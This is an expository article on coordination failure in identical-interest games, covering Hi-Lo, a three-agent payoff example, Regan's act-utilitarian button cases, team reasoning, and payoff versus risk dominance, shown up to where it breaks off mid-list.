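# Pareto-dominated equilibria and coordination failure in identical-interest games

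## Games in which every player receives the same payoff

In an identical-interest game, also called a common-payoff game or a team game, several players choose separately, and whatever they choose, each receives the same payoff as the others. Examples include two rescuers looking for the same lost hiker and warehouse robots whose owner cares only about the total number of orders shipped. The players' interests never conflict, but they can still settle on a combination of choices that is worse for all of them than another available combination, because any player who changes alone lowers the payoff. Such a combination is called a Pareto-dominated equilibrium. Reaching one is a coordination failure, and so is failing to match choices at all.

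The economist Jacob Marschak began the formal study of groups whose members all receive the same payoff in the 1950s, calling it team theory, and control engineers applied it to systems whose parts act on different information. Machine-learning researchers use the same structure when they train several agents on one shared reward. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, list several such uses, including systems in which many agents act independently on policies that a designer wrote centrally.

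### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

A game has players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player in every outcome. An outcome is a combination of actions, one from each player. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player, and higher is better. In the simplest case, each player chooses once, without seeing the others' choices.

The two-player Hi-Lo game, which fits in a small table, is about the simplest identical-interest game with a real coordination problem. Each player picks High or Low. They get 2 each if both pick High, 1 each if both pick Low, and nothing if they differ. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

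| | Second player: High | Second player: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First player: Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player picks High, the first player gets 2 from High and 0 from Low. High is therefore the first player's best response, meaning the choice with the highest payoff given what the others do. If the second player picks Low, the first player gets 0 from High and 1 from Low, so Low is the best response.

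A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Hi-Lo has two equilibria without randomisation, both-High and both-Low. In a third, each player picks High with probability 1/3 and Low with probability 2/3. High and Low then yield the same average payoff, 2 × 1/3 = 1 × 2/3 = 2/3, so neither player can gain by switching. This payoff is lower than in either of the other two equilibria.

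In the strict sense used here, one outcome Pareto-dominates another when every player prefers it. In most games, many pairs of outcomes cannot be ranked this way because one player prefers the first and another prefers the second. When every player receives the same payoff, they all rank outcomes the same way, so any equilibrium with a lower payoff than another, such as Both-Low, is Pareto-dominated. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, use these same payoffs to make the point that two sensible learners in a fully cooperative game can converge to the worse match.

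Coordination failure in Hi-Lo differs from the failure of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In the version of the dilemma that Loftin and colleagues print beside Hi-Lo, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, but a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the partner with 0. Mutual cooperation fails there because each player gains by defecting. In Hi-Lo, neither player has any reason to leave both-High, so their only problem is reaching it.

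### The best joint choice is always an equilibrium

In a game with players 1 to n, a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) specifies one action per player, and uᵢ(a) is player i's payoff. The game has identical interests when uᵢ(a) = uⱼ(a) for every joint action a and every pair of players i and j. A single function u then gives every player's payoff.

The joint action with the highest value of u is a Nash equilibrium, because no player can gain by changing action alone. Any such change leads to another joint action, whose payoff cannot exceed the highest one. Randomising doesn't help either, because the expected payoff is an average of entries in the table, and no average exceeds the largest entry. Emmons and colleagues credit this observation, which they call obvious, to Marschak and his fellow economist Roy Radner, who made it in their 1972 book on teams. It follows that every finite identical-interest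 game has at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Some other games have no such equilibrium, including matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ.

The converse is false, as both-Low shows. Checking whether an outcome is an equilibrium means comparing it only with outcomes that one player can reach alone. In a two-player table, these are in the same row or column. Both-High is diagonally across from both-Low, so moving between them requires both players to change at the same time.

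Nothing limits how much the group can lose this way. Consider a game with actions A and B in which a mismatch carries a penalty:

| | Second player: A | Second player: B |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: A** | M, M | −1, −1 |
| **First player: B** | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Here M is any positive number. At both-B, a player who switches alone reduces their payoff from 0 to −1, so both-B is an equilibrium whatever the value of M, even though the shortfall grows with M. The penalty for switching alone can also be tiny, since any loss is enough to deter a player.

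Real players may be less likely to stay at both-B when M is large. The definition of equilibrium assumes that each player takes the others' choices as given, but a player who suspects that the other might choose A has far more reason to try A when M is a million than when M is 1. Risk dominance is one way to make such doubts precise.

### Three agents and an ambitious action

A second running example has three agents because two-player examples leave out something that matters in larger groups. Each agent chooses between an ambitious action A and a safe action B, and the team's payoff depends only on how many choose A.

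| Agents choosing A | Payoff to every agent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 |

For example, three programs might exchange messages in an old format, B, and be able to switch to a better one, A. B works well while all three use it. Each program that leaves B makes the exchange worse, and A brings a benefit only once all three have switched.

There are eight joint choices, and by symmetry four cases cover them.

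- At all-B the payoff is 6. An agent that switches to A lowers it to 3, so all-B is an equilibrium.
- With one agent on A the payoff is 3. That agent can go back to B and raise it to 6, so this is not an equilibrium.
- With two agents on A the payoff is 0. The agent still on B can switch and raise it to 8. (Either of the others could also raise it, to 3, by going back.) This is not an equilibrium either.
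- At all-A the payoff is 8. An agent that leaves lowers it to 0, so all-A is an equilibrium.

All-A and all-B are thus the only equilibria in which nobody randomises, and all-B is Pareto-dominated because it gives each agent 6, while all-A gives each agent 8. There is also a randomised equilibrium in which each agent picks A with probability √(3/11), about 0.52. Its expected payoff is only about 2.87 because the agents often choose different actions.

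Adding a third agent puts more steps between the two equilibria and makes the payoffs along the way worse. If one agent leaves all-B, the team's payoff falls from 6 to 3, and if a second follows, it falls to 0. Even two agents who agreed to move together would lower the payoff to 0, so the team does better only if all three change at once.

### Person-by-person optimality

In team theory, a *team-optimal* solution is the best joint choice, and a *person-by-person optimal* solution is one that no single member can improve by changing alone. The second is a Nash equilibrium of a game with identical payoffs, and Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, treat the two terms as synonyms. "Person-by-person optimal" is arguably less misleading than "equilibrium", which sounds like an achievement, because it suggests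 that optimizing each member's choice separately may not be enough.

The theory also covers members who know different things. Each member then chooses a rule that turns what they observe into an action, and the team's payoff is an average over the possible states of the world. The team is *static* if no member's observations depend on what another member did.

For static teams of a certain kind the gap between the two notions closes. The result is Radner's; it belongs to a line of work that began with Radner and Marschak's discussion paper *Team Decision Problems* (1955) and reached print in 1962. Team theorists usually minimise a cost, so they state it for convex costs, which is the same as concave payoffs. (A payoff is concave when the value at any point between two others is at least the corresponding average of their values, so that its graph is a single hill with no valleys.) Sanjari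 and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, give the conditions one by one:

- the cost is convex and differentiable in the members' actions taken together;
- the expected cost has a lower bound;
- the expected cost is locally finite at the solution, which means roughly that it stays finite under small changes to the members' rules;
- the solution is stationary, so that no member can lower the expected cost, to first order, by a slight change of action, whatever that member has observed.

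A solution that meets all four is team-optimal. Later authors weakened the third condition, which rules out some applications.

The reason is easiest to see without uncertainty. Suppose two members choose numbers x and y, and the team receives −(x − y)² − (x − 1)². The payoff is highest at x = y = 1, where it is 0. If they start at x = y = 0, the payoff is −1. The second member has no reason to move, since y already matches x, but the first can raise the payoff to −1/2 by moving to x = 1/2. The second then moves to 1/2, the first to 3/4, and both choices approach 1 without any agreement between the members. More generally, if the payoff is smooth and concave, its slope is zero in each member's variable at any point where no member can raise it alone. The slope is then zero in every direction, so the point is a maximum.

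Both conditions on the payoff, concavity and smoothness, matter. If the payoff is instead the smaller of x and y, each between 0 and 1, it is still concave but has a sharp ridge along x = y. At any point on the ridge, a player who raises only their own number leaves the payoff unchanged, and one who lowers it reduces the payoff. Every matching pair from 0 to 1 is therefore an equilibrium.

Hi-Lo fails the other condition. If both players pick High with the same probability p, their expected payoff is 2p² + (1 − p)², which has local maxima at p = 0 and p = 1 and a minimum at the randomised equilibrium, p = 1/3. Radner's theorem therefore gives no guarantee in games built on a choice between separate alternatives, which include most of the games in which people and machines have trouble coordinating.

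Person-by-person optimality is also a weaker guarantee in larger teams. Sanjari and Yüksel consider teams with infinitely many members and a cost averaged over all of them. A change by any finite number of members leaves this average unchanged, so no member can improve it alone, and any arrangement, however bad, is person-by-person optimal. A large finite team is close to this position because one member's effect on the average is small and hard to detect amid noise.

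### Identical interests and common interests

The best-known story about coordination is the stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, gives it these payoffs:

| | Second hunter: Stag | Second hunter: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter: Stag** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
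| **First hunter: Hare** | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt resembles Hi-Lo in that both-Stag and both-Hare are equilibria and both-Hare is Pareto-dominated. However, it is not an identical-interest game, because the hunters' payoffs differ when their choices differ. The one who goes for the hare gets 3, and the one who waits for the stag gets 1.

Identical-interest games belong to a wider class, the common-interest games. Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, define a two-person game as having common interests if one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair in the game. The stag hunt qualifies because both hunters prefer (4, 4) to every other pair in the table. An identical-interest game always qualifies because an outcome that gives one player the highest payoff gives it to every player. Players in a common-interest game only have to agree on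 the best outcome, and their payoffs from other outcomes may differ widely.

In the stag hunt, if one hunter abandons the stag, that hunter's payoff drops by 1 and the partner's by 3. Hare also guarantees a hunter 3 whatever the other does. In an identical-interest game, a player who deviates loses exactly as much as everyone else, and no player can secure a payoff that the others don't also receive. For example, an agent that stays on B while the other two choose A gets 0, the same as they do. Results about stag hunts, including much of the experimental evidence on coordination, therefore carry over to teams only with some care.

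### Planners, separate choosers and shared beliefs

A planner who could set every agent's action would avoid coordination failure. In the three-agent game, the planner compares four payoffs, finds that 8 is the largest, and assigns A to all three agents. Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025), in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals*, describe this planner as a "team manager" who knows what all the members know and computes the optimum centrally. The computation may be heavy, since 30 members with two actions each have more than a billion joint choices. But once the manager has found the best joint choice, no coordination problem remains, even if two choices tie, because the manager can pick either.

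A member who chooses separately controls one action and has to guess the others. In the three-agent game, if the other two agents choose A, an agent's choice of A yields 8 and B yields 0. If the other two choose B, A yields 3 and B yields 6. An agent who knows the whole table, including that 8 is the highest payoff, still cannot tell from the table alone which case applies. Garrido-Merchán describes the step from the planner's problem to the members' problem as one that researchers often take without noticing. Treating the team as a single decision-maker gives the right value for the best outcome but leaves out how each member will choose when there are several candidate joint choices.

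Agents who always receive the same payoff can still rank outcomes differently if their beliefs differ, so equal payoffs do not guarantee identical interests. Suppose that in the three-agent game all-B yields 6, while all-A yields 10 if a new component works and 0 if it does not. An agent who thinks the component works with probability 0.8 expects 8 from all-A and prefers it to all-B. An agent who puts the probability at 0.5 expects only 5 from all-A and prefers all-B, even though both agents want only what is good for the team.

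The analysis of identical-interest games therefore assumes that the players share beliefs as well as payoffs, meaning that they agree on how likely each joint choice is to lead to each result. This is a strong assumption for teams of people, and it fails at first in assistance games, where a machine shares a person's payoff but has to learn what it is. The assumption covers only beliefs about the world, so two people who agree on every payoff in the Hi-Lo table can still differ in what they expect each other to do.

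## Why individually rational players may fail to pick the best equilibrium

Nearly everyone who plays Hi-Lo chooses High, and most people would think any other choice foolish. Yet the standard definition of a rational player does not imply that such a player will choose High. According to Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, the philosopher David Hodgson first noticed this in 1967. Later writers have proposed several additions to the definition that would imply High.

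### Where the reasoning in Hi-Lo stops

Standard game theory makes three assumptions about the two players:

1. Each chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, given their beliefs about what the other will choose.
2. The payoff table is common knowledge, which means that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.
3. It is also common knowledge that both players are rational in the sense of the first assumption.

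Suppose the first player thinks the second will choose High with probability p. High then has an expected payoff of 2p and Low has one of 1 − p, so High is better whenever p is above 1/3. The first player therefore needs a reason to put p above 1/3, and under the assumptions that reason can only come from how the second player reasons. The second player will likewise choose High if they think the first is more than 1/3 likely to choose it. To predict the second player, the first must therefore know what the second expects the first to do, but the first has not yet decided. Asking what the second thinks the first thinks the second will do doesn't settle the question, because the same condition applies at every further level.

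No step in this regress is a mistake. If both players expect High, expect each other to expect it, and so on at every level, all three assumptions hold. They also hold if both players expect Low in the same way. Common knowledge of rationality can eliminate an action that is never a best response, and then any action that was a best response only to that one. In Hi-Lo it eliminates nothing, because each action is the best response to itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so the reasoning ends at the first step.

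*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) restates an argument by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If rationality singled out one choice for each player, each could predict the other's choice, so the two choices would have to be best responses to each other. This proves that a unique rational solution must be an equilibrium, but not that such a solution exists. Both-High and both-Low are equilibria, so the argument doesn't rule out either. Sugden imagines a book that lists one rational choice for each player in every game. People could write many such books, each self-consistent but recommending different equilibria, and the three assumptions give no reason to trust one over another.

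Sugden's version of Hi-Lo is about football. One player has the ball and must pass it left or right, and a teammate must run left or right to meet it. The chance of a goal is 10 per cent if both go left, 11 per cent if both go right, and zero otherwise. The day before the match, the coach tells them both to go right. The first player objects that going right is a good move only if the teammate goes right too. The coach replies that the teammate has heard the same instruction, and the player answers that the coach hasn't given the teammate a reason either. On the standard account, this seemingly pedantic objection is correct, because the coach has explained what the two players should do together but not what one should do given what the other is likely to do.

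Making the players less selfish wouldn't help them pick the best equilibrium. Gold and Colman consider players who put weight λ on their own payoff and 1 − λ on their partner's. In an identical-interest game both payoffs are the same number x, and λx + (1 − λ)x = x, so the payoff table is the same for every λ.

### Act-utilitarians and the two buttons

Moral philosophers encountered this problem through act-utilitarianism, which holds that an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act open to the agent. People who all accept this theory are trying to maximise the same quantity, so they are in an identical-interest game whenever their choices interact.

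Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, gives the standard example. Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and neither can influence the other. The world has a value of 10 if both push, 6 if neither pushes, and 0 if only one pushes. Suppose that neither pushes. Each has done what act-utilitarianism requires, since pushing alone would have lowered the value from 6 to 0, but the result is 4 short of the best. In team theory, their behaviour is person-by-person optimal but not team-optimal.

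Regan's point differs slightly from the Hi-Lo regress, which concerns what players can work out about each other. Regan considers an objective form of act-utilitarianism, in which the right act for Whiff depends on what Poof actually does, whatever Whiff believes. Better information therefore wouldn't remove the difficulty. If Whiff knows that Poof won't push, not pushing is still the right act for Whiff.

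Many people's first response is that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push. Regan agrees that this is obvious in some sense, but asks whether act-utilitarianism can establish it. J. L. Mackie defended act-utilitarianism with roughly this response, arguing that rational people of goodwill who know this about each other will act as if they had planned together. Regan points out that Mackie's argument relies on common sense and never uses the act-utilitarian principle.

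A related defence appeals to symmetry. Whiff and Poof are in the same position, so they should do the same thing, and it is best if both push. Regan answers with a different payoff table, in which the value is 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. If they must act alike, pushing is again best. But if both push, either could raise the value from 3 to 4 by not pushing, so neither acts rightly by act-utilitarian standards.

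### Hodgson's stronger claim

Hodgson went further. He thought that people who were all act-utilitarians, and knew this about each other, could not keep promises or rely on each other's word. Piper sets out the argument in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. Much of the good in keeping a promise comes from meeting the other person's expectations. A known act-utilitarian will keep a promise only if keeping it does the most good, which depends on whether the other person expects it. The other person knows this, and will expect it only if they already believe that the promise will be kept, so the first has no reason to keep the promise and the second has no reason to expect it.

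Pruss (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about two people who always receive the same outcome. A utilitarian and an amoral egoist do not differ in this situation, and if each person knows how the other decides, a promise gives neither any reason to expect that it will be kept. Pruss suggests that they would do well to hypnotise themselves into keeping promises. The problem seldom arises in ordinary life because at least one party usually thinks that a promise is itself a reason to act.

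Regan accepts only part of this. If Whiff and Poof agree to push, they both act rightly whether they both keep the agreement or both break it. So the agreement might have no effect, which is a weaker conclusion than Hodgson's. Whether it has an effect depends on other facts about them, such as whether people around them generally keep agreements.

Hodgson's argument about punishment shows where the stronger claim goes wrong. In Regan's version, a dictator named Rex punishes only to deter, and everyone knows he is an act-utilitarian. Suppose there are a fixed number of occasions on which someone might commit an offence. On the last one, punishment would deter nobody, so Rex won't punish. Everyone knows this, so punishing on the second-last occasion can't deter anyone either, and so on back to the first. But the argument works only if nothing Rex does could change what people expect. If punishing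 once made people even slightly more inclined to expect it again, punishment could have good consequences and the backward reasoning would fail.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied to Hodgson in his 1971 dissertation. According to Piper, Gibbard and the philosopher David Lewis both assume that the parties know about past cases. Two act-utilitarians who have arranged to play tennis can each expect the other to turn up because people have kept such arrangements in the past. Piper objects that this begs the question, because a society of known act-utilitarians could never have built up a record of kept agreements.

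Gibbard's reply and Piper's objection answer different questions, so neither refutes the other. Gibbard rebuts the claim that act-utilitarians cannot use agreements, since a record of kept promises is consistent with everything they believe. Piper's objection is to the view that their shared aim would be enough to produce that record. Both positions fit Regan's view that the result depends on facts that the shared aim does not settle.

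### Regan's proof

Act-utilitarianism is only one theory, and a better one might avoid the problem. Regan proves that no theory of a very broad kind can. Call a theory *adaptable* if the people who satisfy it, however many they are, always produce the best result that they could as a group, given what everyone else does. Call it *exclusively act-oriented* if satisfying it depends only on which act a person performs, such as pushing or not pushing. No theory can be both:

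1. Suppose that a theory T is both, and that Poof does not push.
2. Because T is adaptable, Whiff must produce the best available result by satisfying it, even if nobody else does. With Poof not pushing, that means not pushing.
3. Because T concerns only acts, there is nothing else that Whiff has to do. Not pushing is enough to satisfy T.
4. The same holds for Poof when Whiff does not push.
5. So if neither pushes, both satisfy T. They produce 6 when together they could have produced 10, which contradicts the supposition that T is adaptable.

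The third step is the important one because it prevents T from placing any requirement on how Whiff and Poof reached their decisions. Regan also considers giving each of them an infallible method for finding the act that act-utilitarianism requires, but this doesn't help. If neither is going to push, the method correctly identifies not pushing as the required act for each of them. The proof doesn't cover some odd rules, such as one that allows a person not to push only if they move their finger farther from the button than the other person does. Two people can't both satisfy that rule by not pushing. Regan sensibly treats such rules as gimmicks.

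Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, adds requirements about attitudes and reasoning. Each person should be willing to join in producing the best result, and should find out who else is willing, understands the situation and has correctly identified the other willing people. They should then find out what people outside this group will do, work out the group's best joint response, and do their part. If Whiff and Poof both do this, they push. If Poof is selfish and won't push, the group consists only of Whiff, whose best response is not to push.

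The hard part is identifying who else is willing to cooperate. If Whiff and Poof each believe the other is unwilling, neither pushes. Regan counts people as satisfying the theory only if they identify each other correctly, and constructs a procedure meant to show that they can do so in finitely many steps and without circularity. That may be enough for Regan's purpose of finding the most satisfactory theory of right action. But for Whiff and Poof, correctly identifying each other as willing partners is most of the coordination problem, and the theory's guarantee applies only after they have done it.

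### Hayward on reasons for a team

Hayward's *Doing Our “Best”?* applies the argument to a real career choice. A graduate named Henry wants to do as much good as possible. A charity adviser tells him that political reform would be very valuable but needs many people, who are unlikely to join, so he should earn money and donate it. Henry then realises that many able and well-meaning graduates have received the same advice, and that reform is unlikely partly because they are following it.

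Hayward argues that Henry and the others have *team reasons*, which are reasons for each to play their part in the best outcome they could achieve together. But Hayward notes that Henry does best to join the others only if enough of them act on team reasons. Otherwise, he does best to donate. Choosing between team reasons and individual reasons is therefore itself a coordination problem. Hayward concludes that both kinds of reason are genuine and that neither always overrides the other. Institutions and social norms can align them, because once people cooperate by default, someone who reasons individually will also see that cooperating does the most good.

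### Making the best equilibrium a rule of rationality

The most direct response to Hi-Lo is to add an assumption. In their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed that rational players choose a payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever there is one. David Gauthier had suggested a similar "Principle of Coordination" in 1975 and argued that an act-utilitarian could accept it without contradiction. He was right that there is no contradiction, because the principle applies only to choices between equilibria, and in any equilibrium each player does the best they can given what the others do.

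Sugden objects that the principle is addressed to the players together. An individual maximiser has a reason to follow it only if they expect the other player to follow it, and the regress gave them no grounds for that expectation. Gold and Colman add that the new assumption does not explain why High is rational. Harsanyi and Selten themselves regarded it as a stopgap, and Harsanyi later dropped it.

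The philosopher Paul Weirich tries to do without a special rule for groups. In his account, a player first chooses an intention and then an act, maximising expected payoff at both stages. Intending to choose High can start coordination that a choice between acts alone could not. One objection is that my intention can affect your choice only if you can foresee it. If you can't, whether I should intend High depends on what you will do, just as before.

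Camilla Colombo and Francesco Guala, by contrast, leave beliefs about the partner out of the reasoning. In their view, players in a game with one best way of coordinating can infer what to do from the payoffs alone. This avoids the regress, but the partner may not reason this way. If a player has good evidence that the partner always chooses Low, choosing High would yield 0, and it is hard to see why a rational player should ignore that evidence.

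### Reasoning from a simple picture of the partner

Other theories specify what a player expects their partner to do. In *limited-depth* theories, which economists also call level-k or cognitive hierarchy theories, players differ in how many steps they think ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random or takes whatever stands out. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. In some versions, players expect a mixture of lower levels. In Hi-Lo, High has a higher expected payoff than Low against a partner who chooses at random, so level-1 players choose High, and so do players at every higher level.

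Gold and Colman accept that level-1 reasoning may describe how people think but deny that it describes rational players, because the partner is reasoning too, and a level-1 player who noticed this would no longer expect a random choice. Hayward points out that the player contradicts themselves only if they assume the partner reasons the same way. They can reject that assumption, but then they are reasoning about the game themselves while assuming that their partner chooses at random.

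There is also a more practical problem, which appears in a variant of the button game that Regan uses against equal-odds reasoning. Both players receive the value shown:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 5 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

A level-1 player responds to a partner who chooses at random. Against such a partner, Whiff expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, while Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing. So Whiff pushes, Poof doesn't, and they get 5. At level 2, Whiff expects Poof not to push and so doesn't push, while Poof expects Whiff to push and so pushes, and they get 0. At level 3 they get 5 again. Two players at the same level never reach either equilibrium, however high that level is.

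A player using the *Stackelberg heuristic* chooses as if the partner would foresee the choice and respond in the partner's own best interest. Andrew Colman and the economist Michael Bacharach set out the heuristic in 1997. It is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of a market in which one firm moves first and another responds. In Hi-Lo, the partner would respond to High with High, for a payoff of 2, and to Low with Low, for a payoff of 1, so the player chooses High.

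Regan had already examined a similar argument. Whiff reasons that because Poof is an act-utilitarian, Poof will push if Whiff pushes and won't if Whiff doesn't. This inference requires more than Poof acting rightly. If Whiff doesn't push, Poof acts rightly by not pushing, even if Poof would have refused to push in any case. Whiff must assume that Poof *would* act rightly whatever Whiff did, which comes close to assuming that Whiff controls Poof's choice. If Poof controlled Whiff's choice in the same way, each choice would determine the other.

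Gold and Colman point out that players who use the heuristic need not believe that anyone can foresee their choice. They only reason as if their partner could, and in equilibrium their expectations turn out to be correct. That avoids the paradox, but it doesn't justify the heuristic, because it doesn't explain why it is rational for a player who knows that the partner can't foresee the choice to choose as if the partner could.

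Two other ideas have similar problems. One is that people expect others to choose as they do, so a player's choice of High is evidence that the partner will choose High too. Most decision theorists reject this as a reason to choose High, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. The other idea is that players ask what they would agree to if they could bargain. They would certainly agree on High, but because they haven't actually bargained, neither is bound to choose it.

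### Team reasoning

In *team reasoning*, as developed by Bacharach, Sugden and others, a player asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?" The player looks for the combination of choices that is best for the group and, if there is exactly one, does their part in it. In Hi-Lo, that combination is both players choosing High. The player doesn't need the probability p, because they compare whole outcomes instead of comparing their own two actions against a guess about the partner. Individual reasoning is the special case of a team with one member.

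Defenders of team reasoning disagree about when people use it. Bacharach treats this as a matter of psychology. Some players see the situation as a problem for "us" and others don't. A player who does takes into account the probability ω that any given player will, and may act for the team while knowing that the partner might not. Sugden's players team-reason only if they are assured that the others will too. In later work, Sugden also allows a team to follow a convention that is merely good enough, so even both players choosing Low can count as a solution. Gold and Colman note that this version no longer explains why players should prefer High.

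Whether players should reason as members of a team depends on whether the person or the group ought to be making the decision. The philosopher Susan Hurley hoped that a theory of rationality could settle this. Gold and Colman doubt that it can, because rationality in the narrow sense means pursuing given goals effectively, which requires knowing first whose goals they are. Individuals do not take priority just because they make the choices. Economists sometimes model one person as a series of momentary selves, each making its own choice, and few people conclude that the momentary self should always get its way. Gold and Colman suspect that any reason for identifying with a group will have to come from morality.

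Much of this dispute is unimportant in an identical-interest game, because the person and the team have the same goal and nobody has to make a sacrifice. But the problem Hayward describes remains. Team reasoning leads to High provided that the players have common knowledge that they are both team reasoners, and they don't get that knowledge from having equal payoffs.

team reasoning is an advance. The players need common knowledge of a single habit of thought, which would serve them in every game with one best outcome, and no longer need a separate expectation for each game.

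### The proposals in the three-agent game

Almost all of these proposals lead to High in Hi-Lo, so that game can't be used to distinguish them. The three-agent game is more useful for this. In it, the team gets 6 if no agent chooses A, 3 if one does, 0 if two do and 8 if all three do. All-A is the payoff-dominant equilibrium and the best combination for the team, so agents who follow Harsanyi and Selten's rule choose A, and so do team reasoners who are sure of each other.

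Limited-depth reasoners choose B. If the other two agents choose at random, the expected payoff is 2.75 from A and 3 from B, so a level-1 agent chooses B. A level-2 agent expects the others to choose B and does the same, and the team gets 6 at every level from 1 upwards. The margin is small enough that if all-A paid 10, a level-1 agent would expect 3.25 from A and choose it, although the two equilibria would not change. Hayward finds the same reversal in Henry's case. Assuming that others are equally likely to choose either option favours the better outcome in Hi-Lo, but it favours donating when reform needs a great many people to join.

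The Stackelberg heuristic gives no clear answer with three agents. If the other two foresee that one agent will choose B, each of them does best by choosing B whatever the other does, and the team gets 6. If they foresee A, they face a Hi-Lo game in which the team gets 8 if both choose A, 3 if both choose B and 0 if they differ. The first agent can't tell whether A is better than B without knowing how the other two will play that game.

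Team reasoning is also more fragile in the three-agent game. Suppose that each agent is a team reasoner with probability ω, independently of the others, and that the rest choose B. If the team reasoners plan to choose A, the team's expected payoff is 6 − 9ω + 11ω³, which exceeds the 6 from all-B only if ω is above about 0.905. In Hi-Lo, if the rest choose Low, the corresponding threshold for choosing High is 2/3. So a team reasoner who is 90 per cent sure that each of the others is a team reasoner should still choose B in the three-agent game.

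Co-operative utilitarians would adjust in the same direction. If all three agents are willing to co-operate and have identified each other, they choose A. If one of them is certain to choose B, the other two get 0 if both choose A, 3 if only one does, and 6 if both choose B, so their best joint plan is to choose B.

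## Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory compares equilibria in two ways. Payoff dominance compares the players' payoffs. Risk dominance compares how confident each player must be that the others will play their parts before it makes sense to play their own. The two criteria can favor different equilibria, though identical-interest games are a partial exception. Much of the writing on coordination failure concerns games in which the criteria differ.

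### Both criteria in a stag hunt

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. Risk dominance, in its basic form, applies to games with two players, two actions each, and two equilibria from which any player who deviates alone loses. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone.

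Gold and Colman discuss a version of the stag hunt by the game theorist Robert Aumann in which the criteria conflict:

| | Second hunter: Stag | Second hunter: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter: Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **First hunter: Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both-Stag is payoff-dominant because it gives each hunter 9, while both-Hare gives each 7. Both-Hare is risk-dominant because the product of the two hunters' losses from deviating alone is larger there. A hunter who deviates alone loses 7 from both-Hare but only 1 from both-Stag, so the products are 7 × 7 = 49 and 1 × 1 = 1.

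The products reflect how much confidence each equilibrium requires. If a hunter thinks the partner will choose Stag with probability p, Stag yields 9p on average and Hare yields 8p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + p. Stag is better only if p is above 7/8, whereas Hare is better if the partner is more than 1/8 likely to choose Hare. In general, each player needs to think the other is at least some minimum probability likely to play an equilibrium before playing it too. The equilibrium is risk-dominant when the two players' minimums add up to less than 1, and multiplying out that condition gives the product formula. In a symmetric game the two minimums are equal, so the risk-dominant action is the better one against a partner who chooses by tossing a fair coin.

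A bet described by van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, makes the appeal of risk dominance easier to feel. You win $10,000 if a second person accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if that person declines. Accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90 per cent sure of the other person. They think many people would hesitate even if the two could talk first. (Laboratory groups often miss the payoff-dominant equilibrium in related games.)

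### Harsanyi's change of mind

In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance when the two conflict. Their defence, according to Gold and Colman, was that risk matters only to players who are unsure what the others will do, and that it is obvious what to do when one equilibrium is best for everyone. An agreement to play that equilibrium would also enforce itself, because nobody could gain by breaking it alone.

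Aumann challenged the claim about agreements in 1990. In his stag hunt, a hunter who catches hares gets 8 if the partner goes after the stag and 7 if the partner also catches hares. Every hunter therefore wants the partner to choose Stag, even a hunter who plans to choose Hare. A hunter who means to break a promise to choose Stag has as much reason to make it as one who means to keep it, so the partner learns nothing from the promise.

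This argument persuaded Harsanyi, who abandoned the payoff-dominance principle in 1995. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* (2014) gives a second reason for the reversal, which is that the principle says players choose the best equilibrium but gives them no reason to choose it. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), Harsanyi instead measured how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy. He used these measures to estimate how likely each equilibrium is to emerge, and took the most likely one as the solution.

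Aumann's argument does not carry over to identical-interest games, because it depends on a player profiting from being wrongly trusted, which cannot happen when all players share one payoff. A Hi-Lo player who plans to choose Low wants the partner to choose Low too, so falsely announcing High would lower that player's own payoff. The other objection, that the principle gives an individual no reason to choose High, still applies in full because it restates the Hi-Lo regress.

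### Two players, two actions and one payoff

Introductory accounts often present the conflict between the criteria as a general feature of coordination games. With two players, two actions and identical payoffs, it cannot occur. Each cell here shows the payoff that both players receive:

| | Second player: A | Second player: B |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: A** | a | d |
| **First player: B** | c | b |

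Suppose that a is larger than b, and that c and d are both smaller than b. Then both-A and both-B are equilibria, and both-A is payoff-dominant.

1. At both-A, the payoff falls to c if the first player deviates and to d if the second does. The product of losses is (a − c)(a − d).
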